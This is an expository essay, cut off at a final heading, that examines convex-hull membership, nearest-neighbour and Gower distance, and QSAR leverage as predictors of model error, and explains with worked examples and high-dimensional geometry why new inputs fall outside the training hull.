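# Why distance from the training data is a poor predictor of generalisation in deep networks

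## What a distance-based predictor claims

A distance-based predictor of generalisation judges a trained model's answer on a new input by how far that input is from the training data, and trusts the answer less as the distance grows. The idea predates machine learning. Statisticians have long warned against reading a fitted curve far outside the range of the measurements used to fit it. Distance was a reasonable precaution for small regression problems. It works badly for deep networks, though not uniformly, and the reasons differ between kinds of data.

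*Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models* (Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues, 2017) describes classifiers that learn from compounds with known toxicity or bioactivity and then assign a class to new ones, so that a laboratory can decide which candidates to synthesise first. The laboratory learns a compound's true class only after paying for the work, so chemists want some indication beforehand of whether the classifier's prediction is reliable. They call the range of inputs on which a model's predictions deserve trust the model's applicability domain.

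A model's training set is the collection of examples with known answers that it learns from. The model receives each example as a feature vector, a list of numbers such as molecular properties or the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the known answers more or less closely. Generalisation is how well the trained model does on inputs outside the training set. Developers usually measure it by test error. They hold some examples back from training, run the trained model on them, and count the mistakes, or average the size of the errors if the answers are numbers.

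Test error is an average, so a classifier with a test error of 5% gets one input in twenty wrong, but we can't tell from that figure which one. Using test error to predict future performance also assumes that future inputs will resemble the held-back ones. In *Fit without fear*, a survey of the theory of deep learning, Belkin (2021) describes the usual assumption that training data and future data are drawn independently from the same distribution, and acknowledges that it has significant limitations. A distance-based predictor is meant to address both problems.

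### Four old points and two new ones

Suppose a chemist has run a reaction at four settings, combining a temperature of 100 or 200 degrees with a pressure of 1 or 2 atmospheres, and has recorded the yield each time. With temperature in hundreds of degrees, the four feature vectors are (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2), the corners of a square. (*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, a blog post on Laura Ruis's site, uses the same square to explain the geometry.) A model trained on these runs must predict the yield at two new settings. Setting A is 150 degrees and 1.5 atmospheres, the point (1.5, 1.5), and setting B is 250 degrees and 2 atmospheres, the point (2.5, 2).

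The convex hull of the training data is the smallest convex set that contains all the training points. Equivalently, it is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are never negative and that sum to one:

x = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λₙxₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λₙ = 1.

Here the hull is the square and its interior. Point A is in the hull because a weight of ¼ on each corner gives (1.5, 1.5). Point B is outside it because every training temperature is 1 or 2, and no weighted average of ones and twos equals 2.5. Predicting at A is therefore interpolation, and predicting at B is extrapolation.

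The nearest-neighbour distance of a new input is its straight-line distance to the closest training point, unless another measure is specified. A, in the middle of the square, is 0.71 from every corner, while B is 0.50 from the corner (2, 2). B is therefore nearer to the data than A, even though B is outside the hull and A is inside it. People often treat the hull and distance tests as versions of one idea, but here they rank the two points in opposite orders. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, accept that a model may do better just outside the hull, close to known points, than in a thinly populated region within it. They still expect the outside to be harder in most practical situations.

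A distance of 0.50 means little unless it is compared with something, such as the diameter of the training data, which is the largest distance between any two training points. In the example, the diameter is the diagonal of the square, 1.41, so B lies 35% of a diameter from its nearest neighbour and A lies 50%. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) makes the same comparison for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its test images lie outside the hull of the training images, at distances from 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter and 10% on average. The percentage alone doesn't show whether 10% is far enough to affect a network's chance of being right.

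Distance also depends on the units of each variable. If the chemist had left temperature in plain degrees, A and B would both lie almost exactly 50 units from the nearest run, and pressure would have barely affected the comparison. Anyone who reports a distance has therefore chosen a scale, whereas hull membership is unaffected by such a change of units.

### Two meanings of "interpolation"

Machine learning theorists also use "interpolation" to mean fitting the training data exactly, including the noise. Belkin's survey uses the word this way, and so does *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) when it discusses models that fit a noisy training set perfectly, including its wrong labels. Both meanings come from the schoolbook exercise of drawing a curve through every entry in a table to read off values between the entries. The curve passes through all the data, as in the theorists'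 sense, and is read only within the range of the data, as in the other sense.

Whether a model fits its training data exactly is generally a separate matter from whether its predictions are interpolations in the geometric sense. A model that reproduces all four of the chemist's yields has zero training error, but its prediction at B is still an extrapolation. A cruder model that always predicts the average yield has some training error (unless all four yields are equal), yet its prediction at A is an interpolation. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) points out that a training set has a convex hull whether or not the model fits its points. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) distinguish their geometric definition from the "interpolation regime" of models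 with zero training loss.

The two meanings of "interpolation" are easy to confuse, which can lead to bad arguments. Belkin reports that models that fit their training data exactly often predict new data well, contrary to older textbooks' advice. This finding is about training error and doesn't support the view that networks succeed because new inputs fall between old ones. From here on, interpolation and extrapolation refer only to position inside or outside the convex hull of the training data, and a model that fits every training example exactly is called a zero-training-error model.

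### Measures of the data and measures of the model

All the numbers computed for A and B depend only on the data. They would be the same 0.71 and 0.50 for a straight-line fit and a deep network trained on the same four runs, although the two models might predict quite different yields at B. A measure like this is called model-agnostic because it gives the same value for any model trained on the data. It can be computed before training starts, but it cannot explain why one model is right and another wrong on the same input.

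A model-dependent measure uses the activations, gradients or outputs of the model whose behaviour is being predicted. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally to produce its answer, and gradients measure how its output would change if its adjustable numbers changed slightly. A small example in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) shows how such a measure can differ from straight-line distance. Red points lie on a circle of radius 1, and blue points fill a disk inside it with a radius of about 0.89. A blue point at the rim of the disk can be as little as 0.11 from a red one, while two red points on opposite sides of the circle are 2 apart. After training, a similarity score built from the network's gradients reflects what matters for telling red from blue, which straight-line distance misses.

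Distances between embeddings can be model-agnostic or model-dependent. An embedding is the vector that a trained network computes for an input at one of its layers, and distances between embeddings often reflect meaning better than distances between raw features. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) uses a separate embedding network to turn each exam-style question into 1,024 numbers. It defines the distance from a test question to a training set as the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors) to the 100 nearest training questions. This distance is model-agnostic because the embeddings don't come from the model under study, and it would be model-dependent if they came from that model's own layers.

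In practice people mix the two. *Hierarchical modeling of tumor subtypes in cell lines using large-scale genomic datasets* checks each prediction in three ways: the spread of the classifier's probabilities over the classes, the gap between its two most probable classes, and the sample's distance from the training data. Each check flags the worst tenth of the samples. A prediction with no flags is rated high confidence, one flag medium, and two or three low. Because each check flags a tenth of the samples however accurate the classifier is, such a scheme can rank predictions by how doubtful they are, but it doesn't measure how often they are wrong.

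### How strong is the claim?

"Distance predicts error" can mean several things, and the evidence that would support one of them may have no bearing on another.

The strongest version of the claim is that predictions inside the hull are safe. Balestriero and colleagues describe it as commonly agreed that performance falls when a model moves from interpolation to extrapolation, and they set out to refute this. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, made hull membership a practical test for social scientists. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) proposes that interpretation tools report, for each input, whether the model has extrapolated, in which features and by how much. The claim requires errors to be rarer inside the hull than outside it, and rare enough inside to justify calling those predictions safe.

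Barbiero and colleagues compared predictions inside and outside the hull on 109 public classification datasets, using three standard methods, none of them a deep network. They scored predictions by F1, a measure of classification quality on which 1 is perfect. Logistic regression averaged 0.82 inside the hull and 0.78 outside, a support vector machine 0.85 and 0.76, and a random forest 0.88 and 0.82. All three did better inside the hull, as expected, but the gap is modest, and discarding every prediction outside the hull would discard many correct ones. The test also gives only a yes or no, although a prediction at a point close to the hull might still be trustworthy, as *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) observes. Images pose a more basic problem, since Balestriero and colleagues found practically no test images inside the hull.

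A graded version of the claim is that predictions are more reliable for inputs closer to the training data. *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain* turns this into a rule for chemical models. Each training compound has its own threshold distance, and a new compound is inside the applicability domain if it falls within the threshold of at least one training compound. The number of training compounds whose thresholds it falls within serves as a measure of reliability. According to *No Longer Confidential*, neighbour-counting methods in general assume that errors are smaller where training data are plentiful. The paper adds that such scores should rank predictions from small error to large, but are not meant to estimate the error itself.

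The matching evidence is a correlation between distance and error across test examples with known answers. It can be measured with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the ordering. Because a classifier is either right or wrong on each input, one can also sort the inputs into bands by distance and compare accuracy between bands. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, found that networks that classify handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs were more often right on test samples closer to the training set. Closeness also tracked accuracy better than hull membership did. But the study measured distance using the activity of each network's last hidden layer, so it supports a model-dependent distance and does not show that distance between pixels predicts accuracy.

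Distance can correlate with error and still be of little use. If accuracy were 97% in the band nearest the training data and 93% in the farthest, distance would predict error, but there would be no sensible place to set a threshold.

The claim also applies to whole datasets. Of two new datasets, the one nearer to the training data should give higher accuracy. *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020) estimates a trained classifier's accuracy on unlabelled test data from the difference between the training and test distributions. *A Bag-of-Prototypes Representation for Dataset-Level Applications* (2023) reports a strong negative correlation between its measure of train–test distance and classifier accuracy. Each dataset is a single point in such a correlation. If a classifier gets 90% of sharp photographs right and 60% of blurred ones, and the blurred set is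 farther from the training data, distance ranks the two sets correctly. It may still be no help in finding which blurred photographs the classifier gets wrong.

### One input, one dataset, one future model

A distance measure can be judged only after specifying what it should predict. A chemist with a single molecule needs to predict the model's error on that input. A hospital considering a classifier developed elsewhere mostly needs to predict its accuracy across the hospital's own patients. A measure that predicts accuracy on a dataset can still fail to predict error on a single input, so each use needs its own test.

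Developers who fine-tune a model, that is, continue its training on a smaller and more specialised set of examples, also want to know in advance what else will change. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained language models to follow one value at a time and measured how their adherence to other values shifted. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values had a rank correlation of 0.05 with the measured shifts, compared with 0.45 for the best measures based on the model's activations.

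## The classical tests: hull membership and distance as a share of the data's spread

A linear model fitted to survey data might show that one more year of education raises annual income by $1,000, which implies that fifty more years would raise it by $50,000. The political scientists King and Zeng use this example to show that a fitted equation gives an answer for any input, however absurd, and that standard statistical output doesn't show when an answer is no longer supported by data. The confidence interval usually widens as the input moves away from the data, but its formula assumes that the model is correct, which can't be checked where there are no observations.

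King and Zeng's tests are for counterfactuals, meaning combinations of values that do not occur in the data, such as a Canada with an autocratic government. If the data contained many rows identical to the input, a researcher could average their outcomes and would need no model. Without such rows, the answer depends partly on the model, and another model that fits the data just as well may give a different answer. King and Zeng call this difference model dependence, and they use hull membership and a scaled distance to judge the risk of it. Both tests use only the inputs, so their results do not depend on which model is chosen.

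### Testing hull membership without building the hull

The obvious way to test whether a point is in the hull is to construct the hull and see which side of its boundary the point is on. The boundary is a polygon in two dimensions and a set of flat pieces, called facets, in higher dimensions. With n points and k variables, the number of facets can be on the order of n to the power k/2, which for 100 points and 10 variables is 100⁵, or ten billion. According to King and Zeng, hardly anyone had attempted the construction with more than eight or nine variables, so statisticians who defined extrapolation by the hull did not check for it in realistic datasets.

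King and Zeng skip the boundary. It is enough to find out whether any permissible weights, non-negative and summing to one, average the training points to the new point x. This is a linear programme, a standard type of problem in which a solver looks for numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns are the n weights. There is one equation for each variable, which makes the weighted average equal to x in that variable, and one more that makes the weights sum to one. A linear programme normally also has a quantity to minimise. Here there is none, so the solver stops as soon as it has found any solution or has established that none exists. With 100 points and 10 variables it has 11 equations in 100 unknowns, and King and Zeng report that their program finishes in seconds even with very large numbers of variables. (They learned afterwards that Kallay had published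 a related method in 1986, in a note that almost nobody had cited.)

A case with three training points, (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), is small enough to solve by hand. Call their weights a, b and c. For the new point (1, 1) the equations are:

4b = 1, 4c = 1, a + b + c = 1.

The solution is a = ½, b = ¼ and c = ¼. No weight is negative, so (1, 1) is inside the hull. For (3, 3), the first two equations become 4b = 3 and 4c = 3, so b and c are both ¾. Since the weights must sum to 1, a would have to be −½. That weight is negative, so (3, 3) is outside the hull.

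Both coordinates of (3, 3) are within the training data's range of 0 to 4, so checking each variable separately would not flag the point. The hull test flags it because the data contain high values of each variable but never of both together. Detecting such combinations is the main advantage of the hull test over a table of minimums and maximums.

King and Zeng acknowledge two weaknesses in the test. First, it is sensitive to outliers. If a typing error added a fourth training point at (100, 100), the point (3, 3) would then be inside the hull, although nothing near it had changed. They assume that researchers remove outliers beforehand, and note that outliers can only make the test too lenient, so a finding of extrapolation still stands. Second, a point inside the hull can be farther from the data than one outside it, as with the chemist's settings A and B, so King and Zeng add a measure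 of distance.

### Distance as a fraction of the way across the data

The statistician J. C. Gower devised the distance that King and Zeng use. For each variable, take the absolute difference between the new input x and a training point z, and divide it by the variable's range r, its maximum minus its minimum in the data. The Gower distance is the average of these fractions over all K variables:

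G² = (1/K) × ( |x₁ − z₁|/r₁ + |x₂ − z₂|/r₂ + … + |x_K − z_K|/r_K )

King and Zeng write the measure as a square because its square root meets the formal definition of a distance, but they interpret the squared value. A value of 0.3 means that going from one point to the other is like going 30% of the way across the data. In the triangle above, both ranges are 4, so the distance from (1, 1) to its nearest training point is (¼ + ¼)/2 = 0.25. The distance from (3, 3) to its nearest training point is 0.5.

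Dividing by the range makes the distance independent of the units. The chemist's setting B is 0.25 from its nearest run and setting A is 0.50 from every run, whether temperature is in degrees or in hundreds of degrees. The formula also handles yes-or-no variables, counting a match as 0 and a mismatch as 1. But it gives every variable the same weight, including any that have no effect on the outcome. An average over very many variables also tends to be similar for every pair of points. And an outlier in one variable widens that variable's range, which makes all the other points look close together in it.

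To summarise the distances between a new input and the n training points, King and Zeng suggest calculating the share of training points that lie within one "geometric variability" of the input. They describe this quantity as roughly the average distance between all pairs of observations, so it adapts to how spread out the data are. In their view, observations farther away normally provide little information about the input. They call this a rule of thumb that they have found useful, and they do not derive it from a tolerable level of error. The software that carries out both tests uses one geometric variability by default and lets the user change it, according to its manual, *WhatIf* (Stoll, King and colleagues, 2020).

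King and Zeng tried the tests on data from the State Failure Task Force, which aimed to predict state failure. Each row describes one country in one year by its trade openness, infant mortality, level of democracy, share of the population in the military, population density and legislative effectiveness. The data's geometric variability is 0.1176, which they round to 0.1. They changed only the level of democracy in four rows.

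| Country and year | Hypothetical change | Position | Share of the data nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1996 | to an autocracy | outside the hull | only a few observations within 0.15 |
| Saudi Arabia, 1996 | to a full democracy | outside the hull | practically none within 0.10 |
| Poland, 1990 | to an autocracy | inside the hull | about a quarter within 0.15 |
| Hungary, 1989 | to a full democracy | inside the hull | about a quarter within 0.10 |

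Some past autocracies resembled Poland in the other respects, but none resembled Canada. King and Zeng chose these cases because the right classification seemed obvious, and both tests agreed with it. This is somewhat reassuring, but it only shows that the tests match expert judgement. Canada did not become an autocracy, so we can't check a prediction of what would have happened if it had.

They then made the same kind of change to every full democracy and every autocracy in the data, 5,814 country-years in all. Only 28.4% of the altered rows were inside the hull. The share was 53.1% for democracies turned into autocracies and 17.6% for autocracies turned into full democracies. Even among the altered autocracies inside the hull, an average of just 8.2% of the data was nearby. King and Zeng conclude that much of the research on the effects of democracy depends more on its models than on its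 data.

### Why predictions far from the data can disagree

The case for using distance rests on an inequality that King and Zeng prove in a few lines. Let g₁ and g₂ be two models, let x be the new input, let c be the centre of the data (or of a large enough cluster near x), and let d be the distance from c to x. The proof needs two assumptions.

The first assumption is that the models give about the same prediction at the centre, so that g₁(c) − g₂(c) is close to zero. This is plausible for two models that fit the data about equally well. The second is that the models have finite Lipschitz constants, L₁ and L₂. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input, so between c and x the two models' outputs can change by at most L₁d and L₂d.

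Adding and subtracting the predictions at the centre splits the disagreement at x into three parts:

g₁(x) − g₂(x) = [g₁(x) − g₁(c)] − [g₂(x) − g₂(c)] + [g₁(c) − g₂(c)].

The size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes of its parts. The first part is at most L₁d, the second at most L₂d, and the third is close to zero, which leaves

|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × d, approximately.

The limit on disagreement therefore grows in proportion to distance, though the actual disagreement need not. Suppose two models with one input variable both predict 0 at the centre, and their predictions rise by 2 and 3 per unit. At a distance of 5 the bound is (2 + 3) × 5 = 25, but the models predict 10 and 15, so they differ by only 5. They would differ by the full 25 if the second model's prediction fell by 3 per unit instead. Two such models must nearly agree close to the centre, but they may also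 agree far from it. In a deep network, L can be so large that the bound allows large disagreements even at short distances.

The inequality also does not directly bound error, since two models may agree perfectly and both be wrong. Replacing g₂ with the true relationship gives a bound on error by the same algebra, but this requires knowing that the model is accurate at the centre and how steep the true relationship can be. Nobody has measured that steepness outside the data.

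The hull does not appear in the proof either. The proof uses distance from the centre of the data, which King and Zeng connect to hull membership by observing that points outside the hull are generally farther away. The triangle, whose centre is (1.33, 1.33), has exceptions. The point (2.1, 2.1) is outside the hull but 1.08 from the centre, while (3.8, 0.1) is inside the hull but 2.76 from the centre. The proof also does not cover functions that jump from one value to another, such as the predictions of a random forest.

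Disagreement of this kind occurs in published research. In *Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference* (2007), King and Zeng discuss a study by Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis of whether United Nations operations help to secure peace after civil wars. King and Zeng took 122 wars and switched, one war at a time, whether there had been a particular type of UN operation. On average, only 1.3% of the data was near the altered case. They then added one term to the original model to let the UN's effect vary with the length of the war. Measures of fit didn't clearly favour either version. In the original model the UN does most good after short wars, whereas in the modified one it does most good after wars lasting ten years and its effect after short wars is not statistically significant.

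This illustrates well how a small change in a model can matter far from the data. It is weaker evidence that distance predicts how much models disagree, because King and Zeng picked the alternative model themselves. A fair test would compare many models on both near and distant cases. We also can't tell from the data which of the two models is right about a distant case.

### Leverage and the applicability domain

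Chemists developed their own version of the distance test for quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models, which predict a compound's biological activity or toxicity from its structure. They call the numbers that describe a compound its descriptors. Regulators wanted to know when they could accept such predictions in place of laboratory tests. In November 2004, member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on principles for validating the models (OECD, 2023). One principle is that every model needs a defined applicability domain because, according to the OECD, each model can make reliable predictions only for certain types of structure, property and mechanism. The OECD did not prescribe a method for defining the domain and recommended further work on it.

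The ideal is close to the one behind the hull test. A definition quoted in *QSAR Development for Plasma Protein Binding* holds that a model should predict within its domain "by interpolation not extrapolation". In practice the commonest measure is leverage, according to *Probing the origins of human acetylcholinesterase inhibition via QSAR modeling*, which gives the formula

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x.

Here X is the table of training data, with a row for each compound and a column for each descriptor, usually plus a column of ones for the model's constant term. The row for the new compound is x. The usual cut-off is h* = 3(p + 1)/n, for p descriptors and n training compounds, which is three times the average leverage of the training compounds.

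Leverage measures distance from the centre of the training data. *Quantitative structure–activity relationship to predict the anti-malarial activity* relates it to the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the centre relative to the data's spread in that direction and accounts for correlations between variables. A compound can therefore have high leverage when its descriptor values are individually ordinary but unusual in combination, just as the point (3, 3) failed the hull test.

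The two tests can still disagree. For the chemist's four runs, a linear model with temperature and pressure has a leverage cut-off of 3 × 3/4 = 2.25. Setting A has a leverage of 0.25, each of the four runs has 0.75, and setting B has 1.5, so B is outside the hull but well below the cut-off. Repeating every run ten times would divide all these numbers by ten and leave both tests' results unchanged. Leverage is lowest at the centre, so A counts as the safest input of all, even though B is closer to its nearest run than A is. *QSAR study and rustic ligand-based virtual screening* treats predictions above its cut-off of 0.44 as extrapolations, but it defines extrapolation by leverage, not by the hull.

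Chemists often display the results in a Williams plot, which shows the standardised residual (the model's error divided by its typical size) against leverage. *QSAR study and rustic ligand-based virtual screening* limits the residual to 2 standard deviations and *Integrated In Silico Discovery of Thymoquinone Analogs Targeting the Keap1–Nrf2 Pathway* limits it to 3, but both use the same rule for leverage. Computing a residual requires the true answer, so only leverage is available for a compound that nobody has tested.

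In linear regression, the variance of the prediction at x is the variance of the noise multiplied by the leverage h, so leverage shows how uncertain the prediction is if the linear model is correct. In political science, Philip Schrodt argued that the variance of a prediction already does everything the Gower distance is supposed to do. King and Zeng answered that the variance formula assumes the regression model holds exactly, so it cannot reveal that a different model would give a different answer. Their objection applies equally to leverage, and it is stronger when the model isn't linear, as in the anti-malarial study, which is based on artificial neural networks. Leverage in that study still describes where a compound lies among the training compounds, but it no longer gives the uncertainty of the model's prediction.

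Classifiers also commonly make errors near the boundary between two predicted classes, and distance from the training data doesn't measure closeness to that boundary. *PROFIS*, a method for designing libraries of candidate molecules, distinguishes between compounds far from the training data and compounds near the boundary. A compound can be surrounded by training examples and still be hard to classify, because some of its neighbours are active and others are not.

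Chemists can test whether a domain is worth using by comparing performance between bands of distance, as *Machine Learning for Toxicity Prediction Using Chemical Structures* describes. The same review cites a screening study in which removing the half of the molecules with the lowest applicability scores improved performance. *QSAR Development for Plasma Protein Binding* compares several definitions of the domain by how much discarding the compounds outside it improves performance, and by how many compounds remain. Both figures are necessary because a very strict domain could perform well by keeping only a few easy compounds.

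In practice, modellers often don't state an applicability domain. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models*, which covers models of how chemicals disrupt thyroid hormones, found no explicit domain for 32 models, about 37% of the total. It also reports that no method of defining one is generally accepted.

### Is the hull test too strict?

Nicholas Sambanis and Alexander Michaelides challenged the hull test with a Monte Carlo study, which used data simulated from a known distribution. Each observation had an even chance of belonging to the treated or control group, so both groups came from the same population, and they reasoned that comparisons between such groups should be safe. Yet when they switched an observation from one group to the other, the hull test often classified the result as an extrapolation, and more often with fewer observations or more variables.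 They concluded that the test was too severe. King and Zeng (2009) set out this argument and reply to it in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*.

This dispute stems from a disagreement over what counts as within the data. Sambanis and Michaelides include any value the population could produce, while King and Zeng include only what the sample contains. King and Zeng give the example of a variable observed at 0, 1 and 3. If it follows a Poisson distribution, which can produce any whole number from zero upwards, a prediction at 200 would pass the population standard. If it follows a normal distribution, which can produce any number, every prediction would pass. King and Zeng concede that the population standard can be reasonable for a researcher who knows the distribution, the form of the model and that the model will still hold for the new case, but they think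 this almost never happens with real data.

They answered the simulations by repeating them and measuring the average distance from an observation to the closest one in the other group. This distance also grew as observations became fewer and variables more numerous, so they argue that the hull test was responding to a real scarcity of nearby data. They point out that dividing each of ten variables into ten intervals gives ten billion combinations, and a thousand observations can occupy only a tiny fraction of them.

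This is a convincing reply to the claim that the test malfunctions, but a less convincing defence of the test's usefulness. Sambanis and Michaelides's results suggest that for randomly scattered data, the numbers of observations and variables largely determine how many points are inside the hull. If nearly every point is outside, the test can't separate good predictions from bad ones, even if it correctly indicates that the data are sparse.

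King and Zeng had already faced a similar complaint from Doyle and Sambanis, who claimed that with 122 observations and 11 variables no new point would be inside the hull. King and Zeng constructed a dataset of that size in which every altered case is inside. This disproves the claim as stated, but the ten control variables in their example are always equal to one another, so the data vary in only two dimensions. Their evidence from a survey experiment by Michael Hiscox is more persuasive. With all 942 observations, 98.7% of the altered cases were inside the hull, compared with 78.7% for a random 122 observations and 50% for a random 22. Many altered cases can therefore be inside the hull even when the sample is small, but reducing the number of observations alone cut the share by about half.

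Sambanis and Michaelides also cited a theorem by Elekes (1986), but King and Zeng object that it doesn't apply. The theorem concerns points drawn from a whole bounded region, whereas a counterfactual in these studies is an observed row with one entry switched. King and Zeng add that for 500 observations and 2 variables, the theorem's upper limit on a probability is 125, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. But the bound is n/2ᵏ for n observations and k variables, so it halves with each added variable. The hull of 500 points in a 20-dimensional ball fills less than one two-thousandth of the ball's volume.

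## Why new inputs fall outside the hull in high dimension

The bound that Sambanis and Michaelides cited against the hull test applies much more strongly to image classifiers than to studies of civil war, because even a small colour photograph has thousands of variables, one for each colour channel of each pixel.

Another, simpler reason a hull can miss new inputs is that it has too few points to enclose any volume. Two points span at most a line and three at most a plane, so N points span at most N − 1 dimensions. If the features outnumber the training points, the hull is flat, and a new point will almost never land on it. Barbiero and colleagues concluded that computing the hull is then "ultimately useless". But CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so its hull does have volume, and we need to know how much.

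### Elekes's bound

Elekes (1986), in *A geometric inequality and the complexity of computing volume*, wanted to show that no fast algorithm can accurately compute the volume of a convex set in many dimensions. The inequality he needed also limits the volume of a hull, and its proof is only a few lines long.

Let the training points x₁ to x_N lie anywhere in a ball of radius 1 centred on the origin, and let z be a point in their hull. By definition z is a weighted average of the training points. Taking the dot product of both sides with z (multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results) gives

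z·z = λ₁(x₁·z) + λ₂(x₂·z) + … + λ_N(x_N·z).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the numbers xᵢ·z. An average can't be larger than all the numbers in it, so at least one training point satisfies xᵢ·z ≥ z·z. For that training point, the squared distance from z to the midpoint between xᵢ and the origin is

|z − xᵢ/2|² = z·z − xᵢ·z + |xᵢ|²/4 ≤ |xᵢ|²/4.

So z is in the ball whose diameter runs from the origin to xᵢ. Every point of the hull is in at least one of N such balls, each with a radius of at most ½. Volume in d dimensions is proportional to the d-th power of the radius, so each small ball fills at most 1/2ᵈ of the large one, and the hull fills at most N/2ᵈ of it.

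With 1,000 training points in 10 dimensions, the hull fills at most 98% of the ball's volume, a limit that rules out almost nothing. But in 100 dimensions, a billion points enclose less than 10⁻²¹ of the volume, so a new input drawn uniformly from the ball has less than a 10⁻²¹ chance of falling inside the hull.

The proof holds wherever the training points lie in the ball, so choosing them cleverly doesn't help. But it assumes that new inputs are spread evenly through the ball, and real inputs aren't. If new inputs all fell close to the centre, a small hull could contain them all.

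### How many points would be enough?

The hull of randomly drawn training points encloses much less volume than Elekes's bound allows. According to *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (2020), it takes roughly d^(d/2) random points in a ball to enclose most of it, which is 10¹⁰⁰ points in 100 dimensions. For Gaussian data, in which every coordinate independently follows a normal distribution, Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues give a threshold of about e^(d/2) in *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (2018), or 5 × 10²¹ points in 100 dimensions.

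Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so images lie in a box, which takes fewer points to fill than a ball. *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube*, by Dyer, Füredi and McDiarmid, gives a threshold of about 1.213ᵈ points when the points are random corners of a d-dimensional cube. In 100 dimensions this is about 250 million, so a billion points might be enough in the cube, though they are far too few in the ball. For the 784 pixels of an image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the cube's threshold is above 10⁶⁵. These figures are rough because all the thresholds are limits for very large d, but in 784 dimensions every shape on the list needs far more points than any dataset could contain.

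Balestriero and colleagues begin their case with a theorem that sets a much lower threshold. Under the theorem as printed, for Gaussian data, the probability that a new sample lies inside the hull tends to 1 when N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 when N is below it. In 100 dimensions, the threshold would be about 11 trillion points. They credit the theorem to Bárány and Füredi, but the 1988 result by Bárány and Füredi is about a different event. It gives the probability that N points drawn from a ball are all vertices of their own hull, meaning that none lies in the hull of the others. This probability falls from near 1 to near 0 when N is around 2^(d/2), up to a factor of a power of d.

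The figure 2^(d/2) comes from Elekes's bound, by an argument that also appears in *On the 1-convexity of random points in the d-dimensional spherical layer* (2018). Each of the N points has a chance of at most (N − 1)/2ᵈ of being inside the hull of the rest. The chance that at least one of them is inside is therefore at most N(N − 1)/2ᵈ, which stays small until N approaches 2^(d/2). That bound adds up the chances for all N training points, whereas the chance that a single new input is inside their hull is at most N/2ᵈ. With 100 dimensions and 11 trillion points, this is less than one in 10¹⁷, yet under the printed theorem interpolation becomes nearly certain beyond 11 trillion points.

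Elekes's bound is for a ball, but the printed theorem fails for Gaussian data too. The threshold from Bonnet and colleagues is e^(d/2), while the theorem's 2^(d/2) is only about e^(0.35d). For sample sizes between the two thresholds, the theorem implies that nearly every new sample is inside the hull, when nearly every one is outside. With the correct threshold, interpolation becomes likely only with far more data, so the conclusion of Balestriero and colleagues is stronger than they claimed.

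Simulations in a few dimensions also suggest faster growth than the printed formula. In a reproduction of one of the paper's experiments on Laura Ruis's site, an even chance of interpolation takes about 10 training points in 2 dimensions and about 250 in 7. The number needed grows by a factor of about 1.9 per dimension, compared with 1.4 for 2^(d/2). This is only a rough check, since growth over so few dimensions may not match growth in the limit of high dimension.

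### Affine dimension and intrinsic dimension

Natural images occupy only a small part of pixel space, since most combinations of pixel values look like static. Many researchers suppose that these images lie on or near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Data that can be described with only a few variables should take far fewer points to cover, so the hull test might seem more useful for images than the number of pixels suggests.

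Whether a new input falls outside the hull of the training data depends on the data's affine dimension as well as its intrinsic dimension. The intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to locate a point within the dataset, and the affine dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains all the data. On a circle, the angle alone locates any point, so the intrinsic dimension is 1, but no straight line contains the circle, so its affine dimension is 2. However many training points we take from a circle, a new point elsewhere on it will be outside their hull, because the arc between two neighbours bulges beyond the straight line joining them. On a straight line both dimensions are 1, and any new point between two training points is inside their hull.

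Balestriero and colleagues tested this on three kinds of artificial data, estimating each probability from 500,000 random trials. When they drew Gaussian points in d dimensions, the training set size needed for a given chance of interpolation grew exponentially with d. It also grew exponentially when they drew points from a single curve that bends through all d dimensions, even though the curve's intrinsic dimension is 1. When they kept Gaussian data in a flat four-dimensional subspace and added more coordinates to the surrounding space, the required size stayed the same.

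The last experiment explains why every altered case was inside the hull in the dataset King and Zeng built, which had 11 variables but an affine dimension of only 2. Similarly, recording the same temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit adds a feature without increasing the affine dimension.

The result for curves was observed in experiments and can't hold for every curve. On a zigzag made of straight segments, a new point is inside the hull if its segment has a training point on each side of it. The amount of data needed then grows roughly in proportion to the number of segments, even if each segment points in a new direction. But low intrinsic dimension doesn't guarantee interpolation, because a circle is one-dimensional and every new point on it is outside the hull of the training points.

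### Test images in pixel space

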